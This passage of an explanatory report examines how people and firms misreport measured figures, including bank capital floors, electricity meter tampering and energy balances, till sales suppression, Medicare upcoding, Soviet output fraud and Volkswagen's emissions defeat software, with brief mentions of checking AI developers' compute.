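The *output floor* goes further. Once fully in force, it prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. A bank whose total is €100 billion under the standard weights and €60 billion under its own models has to count €72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by lowering its estimates further. Its estimates no longer set its capital, much like those for the German waiting loans, and the bank may report them more honestly for the same reason. But its capital also stops responding to risk. A bank whose models give €85 billion is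 above the floor, so it can still gain by understating risk.

The floor is expensive for banks and politically contested. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) put the increase in EU banks' risk-weighted assets at €500 billion by 2033. The United States has since rejected the floor. This leaves the EU with difficult decisions, according to *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). France's supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU version, but the Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting them, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that, of the options under discussion, making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033.

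The use test still applies alongside these limits. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, sets out the UK's version in *Use and experience tests* (2024). It will not normally object if a bank's internal figures leave out regulatory floors, extra margins for uncertainty or adjustments for a downturn. Each of these safeguards can therefore create a legitimate gap between the figure a bank uses and the figure it reports, and a supervisor has to distinguish that gap from one that arises because the bank is hiding risk.

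The PRA also expects a bank's ranking of borrowers for capital purposes to play an essential role in its internal rankings. In the German results, the approved models ranked borrowers well but reported probabilities that were too low. A bank could therefore use the same ranking for every lending decision and still hold too little capital.

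## Utility meters and shop tills: readings a second party also uses

An electricity customer and supplier both depend on the meter's reading, but the customer pays less if it reads low and the supplier earns more if it reads high. By contrast, a borrower rarely sees the risk estimate that a bank reports to its supervisor, and has no reason to correct it.

### Who needs the meter to be right

A customer's appliances run the same way whatever the meter records. Suppose a household uses 600 kWh of electricity a month and pays someone to alter its meter so that it records 300. The household doesn't need a second, accurate record, because it doesn't use any record to run the home. In the earlier model of a bank with two figures, *k* measured how heavily the owner relied on the figure. For this household *k* is zero, so the formula for the understatement becomes *t*/*p*. Only penalties and the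 price of altering the meter deter the customer.

A customer with a prepaid meter still gains if the meter records too little, even though its reading controls the supply. The customer buys units in advance, and the current stops when the balance reaches zero, so the balance lasts longer if the meter counts fewer units than the customer uses.

The supplier relies on the reading mainly because it determines the bill, and so the supplier's income. Suppliers also use "smart" meters, which send their readings automatically, to run the network. After a storm, BC Hydro, the power company of British Columbia, Canada, checks meters remotely to see whether an area has power again, so that its repair crews can move on. This check does little to protect the monthly total from misreporting, because a meter that records only half of a home's electricity can still show that the power is on.

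### Comparing a line with its meters

A supplier can check its customers' readings as a group, without trusting any of them, by measuring the energy entering a line or neighbourhood transformer and subtracting what the customers' meters recorded. Part of the difference is technical loss, the energy that wires and transformers lose as heat. The rest is non-technical loss, which includes theft and altered meters but also honest billing errors. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) explains how utilities use this calculation, called an *energy balance*, and proposes using it to look for undeclared AI computing.

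Here is a balance for one month at a transformer that serves 200 homes:

| | kWh |
|---|---|
| Energy sent through the transformer | 60,000 |
| Sum of the customers' readings | 54,000 |
| Difference | 6,000 |
| Expected loss as heat, at 4 percent | 2,400 |
| Unexplained | 3,600 |

Twelve households like the one above, each hiding 300 kWh, would account for the unexplained energy, as would a single workshop with an illegal connection. The supplier can use the balance to identify which neighbourhood to investigate, but not which home.

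It also can't reveal losses smaller than the uncertainty in the calculation. Parshall cites a study that applied readings from 100 real British meters to modelled local networks that lost about 4 percent of their energy as heat. Calculating those losses from half-hourly readings underestimated them by 9 to 24 percent, or up to about 1 percent of all the energy supplied. In the example, 1 percent is 600 kWh, so the supplier can be fairly sure something is wrong when 3,600 kWh are missing, but it would not notice one meter altered to under-record by 300 kWh.

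Small losses are easier to detect by looking for a sudden change. If the supplier always underestimates heat losses by 600 kWh, the error is in both last month's balance and this month's, so a new gap of 300 kWh may stand out. Over short periods, this comparison works only if the meters' clocks agree closely.

Suppliers have found much of the theft through site visits. In 2013, according to figures Parshall cites, five British suppliers got 61 percent of their leads from meter readers, meter operators and teams that investigate theft. Tip-offs, the police and other sources supplied another 24 percent, and data analysis only 8 percent. Although suppliers have an interest in finding theft, British suppliers confirmed 17,423 thefts in 2021/22, against a target of 41,000.

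The customer is less able to check the supplier. A household can read its own meter, but it has no independent total to compare with the bill.

### How much goes missing

Loss rates vary widely. Brazil's regulator reported that distribution networks lost 14.1 percent of the electricity entering them in 2023, with 7.4 points from technical losses and 6.7 from non-technical losses. According to *Evaluating Reforms in Electricity Distribution* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), Pakistan's distribution companies reported total losses of between 9 and 39 percent in 2019–20, while normal technical losses are below 6 percent.

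A supplier that can charge its honest customers for stolen power has less reason to look for thieves. Brazil's regulator therefore limits how much each distributor can recover through its prices for non-technical losses, such as theft.

British Columbia is a well-documented case of a large reduction in electricity theft. At the peak, illegal cannabis growers stole about 850 GWh a year, roughly 1.6 percent of BC Hydro's sales. Parshall's rough estimates imply that between 1,200 and 4,800 sites were stealing power, depending on how much each used. BC Hydro had recorded only 430 to 594 theft cases a year between 2006 and 2010. It then installed smart meters across the province and set up 9,116 measurement points to balance every feeder, the lines that carry power from a substation towards customers. According to BC Hydro's *smart meter fact sheet*, theft was on course to fall to 175 GWh or less.

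The energy balance accounts for only part of the decline in theft. Theft had been declining since 2012, and BC Hydro did not introduce balancing across its feeders until its 2016 financial year. Most of the early reduction came from the smart meters and from analysis of meter and transformer data. The figures come from BC Hydro, and an opposition politician disputed them.

### Trials of meters and cables

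Knowing where theft occurs doesn't necessarily stop it. In Karachi, the power company knew which lines lost the most, and its staff regularly removed illegal hooks from the bare overhead wires. *The Economic and Environmental Effects of Making Electricity Infrastructure Excludable* (Ahmad, Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports that many households put the hooks up at night and took them down early in the morning.

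From 2018 the company sped up its replacement of bare wires with insulated cables that are much harder to tap. Ali and colleagues compared lines that it converted at different times. Conversion reduced losses by 8.2 percentage points, from an average of 38.7 percent, and the effect lasted for at least two years. The earlier draft gives the same reduction as 31 percent of the mean, which implies a lower average of about 26 percent. The number of registered customers and the amount of electricity billed to them both rose, so a large part of the missing consumption had moved onto meters.

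Better meters may achieve less on their own. Meeks, Omuraliev and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial in 20 neighbourhoods of a city in Kyrgyzstan, installing smart meters in 798 homes and leaving the old ones in 846. They also metered the transformers, which let them measure losses independently of the household readings. *Smart meters, electricity losses, and reliability* reports that the new household meters alone did not reduce the signs of theft.

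A likely reason is that the utility never connected the new meters to its billing system and employees continued to read meters and deliver bills by hand, according to a later version of the paper, *Impacts of Electricity Quality Improvements* (Meeks, Omuraliev and colleagues, 2022). The meters helped the network by nearly eliminating voltage fluctuations, but they did not improve the check on customers.

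Billed consumption in the homes with new meters rose by about 51 kWh a month in winter, from an average of about 806 kWh. These households had also acquired more electric heaters, probably because the supply had become steadier, so the rise may reflect greater use rather than less theft. A change in billed consumption is therefore weak evidence about theft unless researchers also know how much electricity people used.

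Two results for prepaid meters show the same difficulty. *Charging Ahead* (Jack and Smith, 2020) studied more than 4,000 customers in Cape Town whom the city moved from monthly bills to prepaid meters at randomly determined times. Their recorded use fell by 14 percent. In Ghana, recorded use rose by 13.2 percent after customers received smart prepaid meters, according to the Daily Times.

The two results are compatible. Jack and Smith explain in an earlier draft that theft was probably unimportant in Cape Town, where the new meters sat in locked boxes outside the home. Most of the fall in recorded use there presumably came from people using less because they had to pay in advance. In Ghana, the new meters recorded consumption that the old ones had missed.

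Bihar, in India, combined smart prepaid meters with energy audits of its lines and transformers. The share of electricity the state's suppliers billed rose from 75 to nearly 87 percent, according to Down To Earth's *Smart meters promise power sector turnaround*. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the meters, the audits or other changes. Better evidence on meters may come from Ethiopia, where a randomised trial with 1,583 firms is still under way (Demeke, Dobermann and colleagues, 2026, *Smart meters for firms in Ethiopia*).

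### When the supplier's own staff alter the meter

A power company loses money when a meter reads low, but an employee who takes a bribe to alter the meter does not. MaltaToday's *Enemalta employees suspended over 1,000 tampered smart meters* reports the energy minister's 2014 announcement that Enemalta, Malta's national supplier, had found about 1,000 tampered smart meters among the roughly 200,000 in use.

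MaltaToday's *1,000 tampered meters?* called the number speculation and pointed out that the €30 million a year that officials attributed to theft also included unexplained technical losses. Later court cases provide firmer evidence. One Enemalta technician went to prison for taking bribes and installing more than 250 tampered meters. Several customers testified that they had paid between €1,200 and €2,000, and MaltaToday reported a top price of €5,200 (*Enemalta customers paid up to €5,200 for tampered smart meters*).

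One of the customers was Enemalta's former head of accounts. MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta head of accounts used tampered smart meter* reports that a court found the tampered meter at his house had cut his recorded consumption by more than half. The meter was there from 2011 to 2014. Although he had managed the accounts of a company that depended on accurate readings, he preferred a false reading at home, where he paid the bill.

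Anonymous letters exposed the scheme. The government then offered an amnesty, which about 400 people accepted, and made anyone caught stealing pay for the electricity plus a further 200 percent, The Malta Independent (2014) reported. Malta's apparent losses (electricity that customers used but the supplier did not bill) fell from 7.64 percent in 2009 to 1.42 percent in 2019, according to National Audit Office Malta's *Smart and RF meters' contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2022). The new meters, the prosecutions and the higher penalties all came in that period, so the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to each.

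The FBI investigated a similar fraud in Puerto Rico. It believed that utility employees and former employees of the meter's manufacturer were charging $300 to $1,000 to alter a home's meter and about $3,000 to alter a business's, according to Utility Dive. Security Magazine reported that an altered meter typically cut the bill by 50 to 75 percent. A household with a monthly bill of $100 would recover a $1,000 fee within 20 months. The utility found that about 10 percent of the meters it sampled had been altered, and the FBI thought the utility's losses could reach $400 million a year, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

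The FBI also warned that remote reading made the fraud very hard to detect. Smart meters remove the visits that gave British suppliers many of their leads, and an altered meter still sends plausible readings. An energy balance can still reveal the fraud, because bribing a technician to alter a home's meter does not change how much energy enters the line. In Lahore, the International Growth Centre's *Advancing energy research with street-level consumption data* applies this check to the supplier's staff as well as its customers, by comparing readings from meters on transformers with those that employees collect by hand.

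### Shop tills and sales tax

The tax office uses a shop's till records to work out the tax it owes but, unlike an electricity supplier, the office takes no part in the sales being recorded.

Software can falsify a till's records, which people generally assume are accurate, according to the OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013). The report describes programs that remove or change records of sales, some built into the till and others run from a separate device. One rough estimate put the sales that Canadian restaurants could hide this way at $2.4 billion in a single year.

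The till works normally during the business day, according to RegFollower, a tax news service, so the owner can see the true sales before the software alters them. Suppose a café takes €3,000 in a day, including 20 percent sales tax, and the owner removes €600 of cash sales from the record. The café saves €100 in sales tax that day, or €30,000 over 300 working days, before counting any saving on income tax. The owner still knows the café took €3,000 and orders coffee and milk based on that figure.

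This is separation, as with the shopkeeper in the earlier example, and the software makes each further lie very cheap.

A tax inspector can try a check similar to an energy balance. If a café bought enough coffee for 12,000 cups and reported selling 8,000, the inspector can ask the owner to explain the difference. But cafés spill coffee and give some away, and the owner may have bought some without an invoice. An electricity supplier measures the energy entering its own line, whereas the inspector relies on purchase records, which the owner can distort too.

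### Tills that keep a protected record

Many governments have responded by requiring tills or attached devices that record each sale in a form the owner can't easily change later. A later OECD report drew on the experience of 21 countries and concluded that such technology had raised substantial revenue and deterred evasion. IBET (2017), a Brazilian tax institute, reproduced the OECD's main figures:

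- In Rwanda, sales tax revenue rose by 20 percent.
- In Hungary, it rose by 15 percent in the industries that had to use the new tills.
- In Quebec, the authorities recovered about €822 million in taxes from restaurants.

These results suggest that the old records had left out a lot of sales. They are weaker evidence about the exact effect of the tills, because revenue can also rise when the economy grows or when officials inspect more often.

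If a till's records can't be altered, a café owner can no longer ring up every sale and delete some afterwards. To hide a sale from the tax office, the owner has to keep it out of the till from the start. If employees serve the customers, the owner then loses a way of checking whether they have pocketed the money. The owner's need for a record therefore protects the tax office, but only in businesses where the owner can't watch the counter. Someone who runs a market stall alone can remember the day's sales well enough without a till.

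### When buyer and seller both gain

When a shop doesn't ring up a sale, the customer is the main witness to it. A business that can reclaim the sales tax on its purchases has good reason to want an invoice, because it needs one to make the claim. A regulator could similarly use a cloud company's invoices to check an AI developer's report of its computing. But a person buying lunch gains nothing from a receipt and may accept a discount for going without one.

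| | Electricity meter | Shop till |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an accurate figure | The supplier, to bill its customers | The owner, to manage stock and staff |
| Who gains if the official figure is too low | The customer | The owner, and the customer if they share the tax saving |
| Who can check it | The supplier, from the energy entering the line | The tax office, from purchases or customers' receipts |
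| How the check can fail | The supplier's staff take bribes, or the theft is too small to notice | The customer agrees to hide the sale |

Suppose a restaurant meal costs €100, including €20 of tax. The owner could offer the customer €8 off for not asking for a receipt and keep the other €12. If the government paid customers €5 for each receipt, the owner's offer would still be better. To beat every such offer with a simple rebate, the government would have to give up nearly all the tax.

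The Brazilian state of São Paulo made it harder for shops to hide sales by rewarding customers who ensured that their purchases were reported. Customers could check online whether a shop had reported a purchase and complain if it had not. In *Consumers as tax auditors*, Naritomi (2019) compared retailers with wholesalers, whose customers are mostly other businesses, and found that the programme increased reported sales by at least 21 percent over four years.

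Naritomi's results suggest one reason why the shops did not outbid the government. Some of the rewards were lottery prizes, and people tend to overvalue a small chance of a large prize. If a ticket costs the government €5 on average but a diner values it at €15, the restaurant has to offer more than €15 to hide €20 of tax.

The other reason is that a shop has to keep the cooperation of every customer it makes such a deal with. If each hidden sale has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a complaint, a shop that hides 100 sales has about a 10 percent chance of at least one complaint, and a shop that hides 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. An earlier version of *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi 2018) found that a first complaint led firms to report 7 percent more receipts and 3 percent more revenue.

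The shops also began to report higher expenses, which customers could not check. This offset part of the gain from the additional sales, but tax revenue still rose by 9.3 percent after the cost of the rewards.

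## Diagnoses, accounts and plan statistics: owners who acted on distorted figures

Unlike the café owner, who knows the true takings, people in an organisation that uses its distorted figures internally make decisions based on the same false figure that goes to the authorities. Relying on the figure should discourage misreporting, but the resulting bad decisions often hurt someone other than the person who supplied it.

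### Diagnoses that set payments

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some younger disabled people. Under traditional "fee-for-service" Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer pays for the care.

Fixed payments would reward insurers for attracting healthy people, so Medicare multiplies each payment by a risk score, which depends partly on the diagnoses in the member's records. Suppose the payment for an average member, whose score is 1.0, is $12,000 a year. If doctors record another illness that adds 0.1 to the score, the insurer receives $1,200 more, whatever the illness costs to treat. Clinicians also use diagnoses to choose treatment, so a false record of heart failure could lead another doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

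Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that people in private plans have risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would under fee-for-service, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. On the payment above, that adds $720 to $1,920 per member each year.

Geruso and Layton examined how the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county changed as private plans grew. Directly comparing average scores in private plans and fee-for-service would be misleading, because sicker or healthier people may prefer private plans. Suppose that scores in a county would average 1.00 under fee-for-service and that private plans inflate them by 10 percent. The county's average would be 1.02 with 20 percent of people in private plans and 1.04 with 40 percent. If both systems recorded diagnoses in the same way, the average would stay at 1.00 no matter who switched.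 The method could still mislead if people in a county became sicker just as private plans grew there.

Private plans' higher scores may partly reflect more complete records, since fee-for-service doctors have little financial reason to record every condition. *Upcoding*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, raises the possibility that insurers also encourage doctors to overstate diagnoses. The difference in scores between the two systems can't show how much each explanation contributes.

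Medicare can overpay private plans even if every diagnosis they report is true. It bases the payment for a condition on the cost of treating fee-for-service patients who have that condition on record. Suppose fee-for-service doctors record a condition only when it is serious and costs $3,000 a year to treat. A private plan that also records mild cases costing $500 receives $3,000 for each of them. The plan's records are more accurate, but Medicare pays $2,500 too much for every mild case.

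Clinicians may also ignore some of the extra diagnoses. A doctor can enter a code for kidney disease and still base treatment on the patient's latest blood test. The code then raises the payment without affecting care, which is closer to separation than to shared distortion. Treatment records could help identify such cases. If a serious diagnosis leads to no tests, prescriptions or further appointments, either the clinicians did not take it seriously or they neglected the patient.

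Scores were highest in the plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as doctor-owned plans, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of 2 Billion* (2015). This is a problem for the argument that reliance protects a measurement, because the doctors in these plans use the diagnoses in their own work. They may keep fuller records, which would explain some of the difference. But doctors who own a plan also share its payments, so they have more to gain from adding diagnoses.

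Geruso recommended giving less weight in the payment formula to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. But if Medicare pays less for a condition because some insurers exaggerate it, insurers have more reason to avoid people who really have it. Colliard's model of bank capital leads to similar advice, with a similar drawback.

### Overstated profits and excess investment

A company that inflates its accounts may mislead its own managers as well as its investors. Suppose a company sells 800 machines a year, but its sales department records 1,000 by counting orders that customers haven't confirmed. Managers who plan for 10 percent growth will build capacity for 1,100 machines when they need only 880.

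McNichols and Stubben (2008), in *Does Earnings Management Affect Firms' Investment Decisions?*, looked for this effect among public companies between 1978 and 2002. They identified three groups that had probably manipulated their earnings: companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated for accounting irregularities, companies whose shareholders sued over improper accounting, and companies that restated their accounts. These companies substantially overinvested in fixed assets, such as factories and equipment, while they were misreporting, but not afterwards.

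The change over time is useful evidence because a company that always spends too freely would have kept overinvesting. McNichols and Stubben interpret the change as a sign that corrected information led to better decisions. If they are right, the people who chose the investments believed the false accounts, or at least relied on them.

Overconfidence could produce the same pattern. A chief executive who expects sales to rise sharply might order a new factory and also record some of next year's revenue early, confident that real sales will soon catch up. When they don't, the company has to correct its accounts and has no reason to keep building. The executive's optimism would have caused both the misreporting and the investment, and accurate accounts might not have prevented the investment.

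The executives may also have known the truth. A struggling company that reports high profits but stops investing could arouse suspicion, so its managers might keep investing to make the profits look real. Exposure of the false profits can itself reduce investment if banks and shareholders refuse to provide more money.

McNichols and Stubben found similar patterns in companies with unusually high discretionary revenues or accruals, the parts of reported earnings that depend most on managers' judgement. The researchers did not select these companies for having been sued, investigated or forced to correct their accounts, so exposure is less likely to explain the patterns. But a fast-growing company may also record many sales before its customers pay, and invest heavily for good reasons. Internal documents would be better evidence because they could show which figures the managers had when they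 approved each project.

Under any of these explanations, the prospect of wasting money on unnecessary factories did not stop the companies from misreporting. It may have stopped others, but the study can't show how many, since they would not appear among the misreporters.

### Why economists trusted Soviet statistics

The Soviet government collected production figures from factories and farms and used them to allocate materials and set new targets. To estimate how fast the economy was growing, Western economists had to decide whether to believe the published totals.

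The American economist Abram Bergson concluded in 1953 that "the Russians seem generally not to resort to falsification". By falsification he meant inventing figures freely or keeping two sets of books. Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, quotes the passage but calls Bergson's defence of the data "more of a hunch than a definitive proof". Bergson was mainly concerned with falsification by the central authorities. He accepted that people lower down falsified figures, but thought the resulting error had some limit.

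People often trusted the central authorities because those authorities needed the figures themselves. Allen argued in *The Validity of Soviet Economic Statistics*, a CIA article, that an economy could not allocate materials centrally without reasonably accurate data. The government therefore wanted honest reports from its factories and punished false ones severely.

Allen also described a direct test of whether the Soviet government kept one set of figures for itself and published another. During the Second World War, the German army captured a 750-page secret edition of the Soviet economic plan for 1941, which US intelligence later obtained. Analysts found that its figures matched the published ones, apart from minor discrepancies that they could explain. The government could hide bad news by publishing nothing, so it had less need to falsify. It also chose flattering definitions. For grain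 harvests from 1933 to 1954, it published the size of the crop in the field, which was larger than the amount that reached the barns, and it did not conceal the change in definition.

The captured plan is good evidence that the central authorities did not keep one set of figures for themselves and publish another, at least for that year. But comparing the secret and published documents could not reveal an error that entered before either was compiled. If a factory had made 80 tractors and reported 100, both totals would have included the 20 that did not exist.

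### What managers reported

Factory managers had strong reasons to exaggerate their output. A director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, according to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010). Harrison studied court and Communist Party records of *pripiski*, fictional output that managers added to their reports. The records cover 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, and 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that party investigators considered proven.

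In the cases with enough information to calculate it, the false output averaged 25 percent of the planned amount in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations. These averages probably overstate the size of a typical lie, because the authorities were more likely to pursue serious cases and had little reason to record minor ones. Former Soviet officials and managers told Western researchers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare.

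Managers usually claimed no more than they needed to. In 16 party cases that give the figure, the lowest false report was 100 percent of the target and the median was 100.9 percent. This matches the earlier threshold model, and the ratchet gave managers another reason not to claim much more.

A factory's customers needed its goods to meet their own targets and would notice if nothing arrived, so they should have been an obstacle to such lies. Some kept quiet because they expected the goods soon. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met that month's target, but it did not finish the work until 15 September. It was then behind for September as well, with 44 percent of the target unmet on the last day. The regional party leadership, whose own reputation was at stake, told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 percent of the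 September target, which it did not complete until the middle of October. The scheme was probably exposed because the factory won third prize in a national competition and its workers complained that they hadn't earned it.

In other cases, the official buyer did not need the goods. In 1960, a district in western Ukraine had to supply potatoes to the industrial east. Its farms sold the local procurement office 2,000 tons on paper, for 680,000 roubles, and agreed to store them until spring and to pay the higher retail price for any they failed to deliver. By spring they had none to deliver, so they paid the office 1.4 million roubles, losing 720,000 roubles to make it appear that they had met the target.

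| Who | What they needed | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Farm managers | A record of meeting the target | The record, at a cost to their farms |
| Procurement office | A record of buying and selling at the planned profit | The record and the profit |
| Planners | Potatoes in the east | A false report |
| Households in the east | Food | No potatoes from these sales |

The farm managers and the procurement office controlled the report, but only the planners and the households needed real potatoes. The procurement office had its own target to meet, but this did not protect the figure from misreporting, because a fictional sale counted toward the target as much as a real one.

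### The gap between reporting and relying

In the illustrative bank model, *k* is the loss from acting on a wrong figure, and whoever chooses the report bears it. In the Soviet system, *k* was large for planners, who could send steel to the wrong place or promise food that didn't exist. It was close to zero for the factory manager who wrote the report, because the manager knew the true output. The manager could lie in the report and still run the factory on the separate, true figure, while the planners operated on the distorted one.

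In *The Data*, Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) described plan statistics as subject to pressure for accuracy from above and pressure to misreport from below. They concluded that the pressure to misreport was stronger, although the pressure for accuracy limited the misreporting. In *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, Grossman (1960) pointed out that the same data were used to make decisions, check whether factories met the plan and determine rewards. The people whose performance the data measured often helped to produce them.

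Relying on a figure therefore gave the planners a reason to check it but did not make the managers honest. The planners could change the managers' behaviour only through inspections, penalties or different rewards. They had plenty of inspectors. Allen lists the factory's chief accountant, quality controllers, the party secretary, the secret police and the state bank. These inspectors generally tolerated small manipulations, such as borrowing 1 percent of next month's output to meet this month's target.

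Local party leaders had a more direct reason to help, since they also needed to report success. Harrison found that most party investigations ended with the manager moving to another post or receiving a lighter penalty. Investigators considered prosecution in only about one case in seven. Managers were valuable to the government, and their superiors could seldom be sure whether a lie was selfish or an attempt to cope with an impossible target.

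The checks seem to have worked better where the government relied most on the output and could measure it more easily. Nutter and colleagues thought exaggeration was greater in low-priority industries and for goods that were hard to measure. Allen wrote that Western experts had visited steel plants representing 40 percent of Soviet capacity and reported no falsification, though they were sceptical about some of the data. Agricultural statistics were less reliable. In Harrison's party records, nearly all the frauds in which the buyer was a full partner, as in the potato case, took place in farming.

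### When the leader needed the good news

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wanted to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising national deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the province of Riazan, promised very large increases. Khrushchev believed him and publicly endorsed the promises, and other regions made similar ones.

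Reported deliveries soared. Farms supplied some real meat by slaughtering large numbers of animals, including horses. Farms and officials also counted some deliveries more than once as the meat passed between provinces, and counted future deliveries as already made. By October 1960, Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million, according to figures from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk that Harrison quotes. The scheme collapsed amid a public scandal in January 1961, and Larionov killed himself.

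Khrushchev needed to know how much meat there was, but he also needed his campaign to appear successful. Harrison concludes that managers' superiors had "overinvested in deceptive claims". He adds that the lies may have done less harm than honest attempts to meet the target, which would have required farms to slaughter even more of their livestock. An accurate report would have been useful mainly if it had persuaded Khrushchev to lower the target, which would have meant admitting a mistake.

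Economists could still use distorted production figures to measure growth if the percentage of distortion stayed the same. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 105. If factories exaggerate by 10 percent in both years, reported output rises from 110 to 115.5, and the growth rate is still 5 percent. If they exaggerate by 15 percent in the second year, reported growth is nearly 10 percent.

Harrison's party cases came in three waves, the largest of which peaked in 1960, whereas the economist Alec Nove had assumed that cheating was roughly constant. Harrison thinks false reports probably had little effect on estimates of long-run growth but may have distorted the figures for particular years.

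Rosefielde is more sceptical of the statistics as a whole, and has argued that even the corrected figures make Soviet growth look implausibly good. Harrison (2003), in *Postwar Russian Economic Growth*, replied that they do not. The CIA's later estimates put Soviet growth per person at 2.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1980, compared with 2.6 percent in the United States and 3.1 percent in Western Europe. Much of this dispute is about prices rather than invented output. If a factory makes a slightly different machine and charges much more for it, the value of its production can rise without it making more machines.

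In the Soviet Union's last years, officials at the centre may have misreported as well as managers. The Los Angeles Times' *Cooking the Soviet Books* reports that several Western experts believed officials were publishing false economic figures to stave off Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Gorbachev needed accurate statistics to show what was wrong with the economy, but the officials who opposed him were better off if it looked healthy.

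## Diesel engines: correct sensor readings and false test results

Soviet planners acted on figures that were already false when they received them. In Volkswagen's diesel cars, the sensor readings used to control the engine were accurate, but the company also used them to produce a misleading test result. When the readings matched the pattern of an official emissions test, software made the exhaust cleaner until the test ended.

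The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of this on 18 September 2015. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. It had sold about 590,000 of the cars in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak* reports that Volkswagen had put the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation.

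### What the engine computer controls

Diesel engines produce soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), two pollutants that the law limits strictly. A computer in the car, the engine control unit, reads sensors for temperature, air pressure, speed and the oxygen in the exhaust. It uses the readings to set when and for how long to inject fuel, and to run the equipment that reduces pollution. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, describe three ways of reducing NOx, each with a drawback:

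| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust recirculation | Sends some exhaust back into the engine | More soot |
| NOx trap | Stores NOx for up to five minutes, then the engine burns extra fuel for a few seconds to clear it | Higher fuel use and more soot |
| Urea injection | Sprays a fluid into the exhaust that breaks down NOx | More complex equipment, and a tank to refill |

A filter catches the soot, but it clogs, so the engine has to clean it about every 500 km by heating the exhaust. Reducing NOx by the first two methods therefore wears out the filter sooner.

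Around 2006, Volkswagen engineers realised that their new engine could not meet both the stricter US limits and customers' expectations. New York's attorney general later alleged that the soot filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Using the NOx controls less on the road made the filter last longer and could save fuel.

Drivers shared these benefits, so they had little reason to complain, like a café customer who gets a discount for going without a receipt. The people who breathed the exhaust had no way of measuring it.

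### How the software recognised a test

Regulators tested cars on rollers, which let the wheels turn while the car stayed in place. The driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The main US test lasted about 31 minutes and covered 11 miles. Standard conditions made the test fair and repeatable, but they also meant carmakers knew exactly what a test would look like.

Volkswagen's software first checked temperatures and air pressure when the engine started. If these were within the range for a test, which they often were on ordinary journeys too, the car started in its cleaner mode. The software then compared the time and distance travelled with the schedules of known tests. Once the car's progress no longer matched any of them, the software switched to the road settings, which changed the fuel injection and, in many versions, the amount of exhaust that went back into the engine.

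Starting in the cleaner mode was safer for Volkswagen, because running a test in the dirtier mode could have exposed the company, while using the cleaner mode on an ordinary trip did it little harm. Some later versions also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, which a driver has little reason to do when the car is on rollers.

Other methods are simpler. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleared its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as a standard test. Its maker had said in 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, but a timer can keep emissions lower during a test without detecting it. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This prevented stalling but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the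 limit. The excess didn't appear in the official test because the air conditioning was off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine.

### The road tests

The first strong public evidence against Volkswagen came from researchers who put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, tested three diesels on five routes in California. The California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, also tested two of them in its laboratory.

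| Car | NOx control | On the road, compared with the US limit | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | About half the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | Urea injection | At or below it, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later connected the study to the scandal.

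A broken part is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes and found none, and cars A and B passed in the laboratory. The road tests also started with warm engines, which should have lowered the NOx readings on the road, because engines usually emit more NOx when cold.

Harder driving could explain part of the gap. Car C also went well over the emissions limit on hills, and car B stayed below it on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on. But car C met the limit on the other routes, so ordinary driving did not have to produce high emissions.

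Measurements like these can show that a car pollutes much more on the road than in the laboratory, but not whether anyone intended it. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. To prove that a car had a defeat device, investigators also needed evidence from inside the company or from the software. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported the Justice Department's account of a meeting where Volkswagen staff disagreed about the project.

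### The evidence in the code

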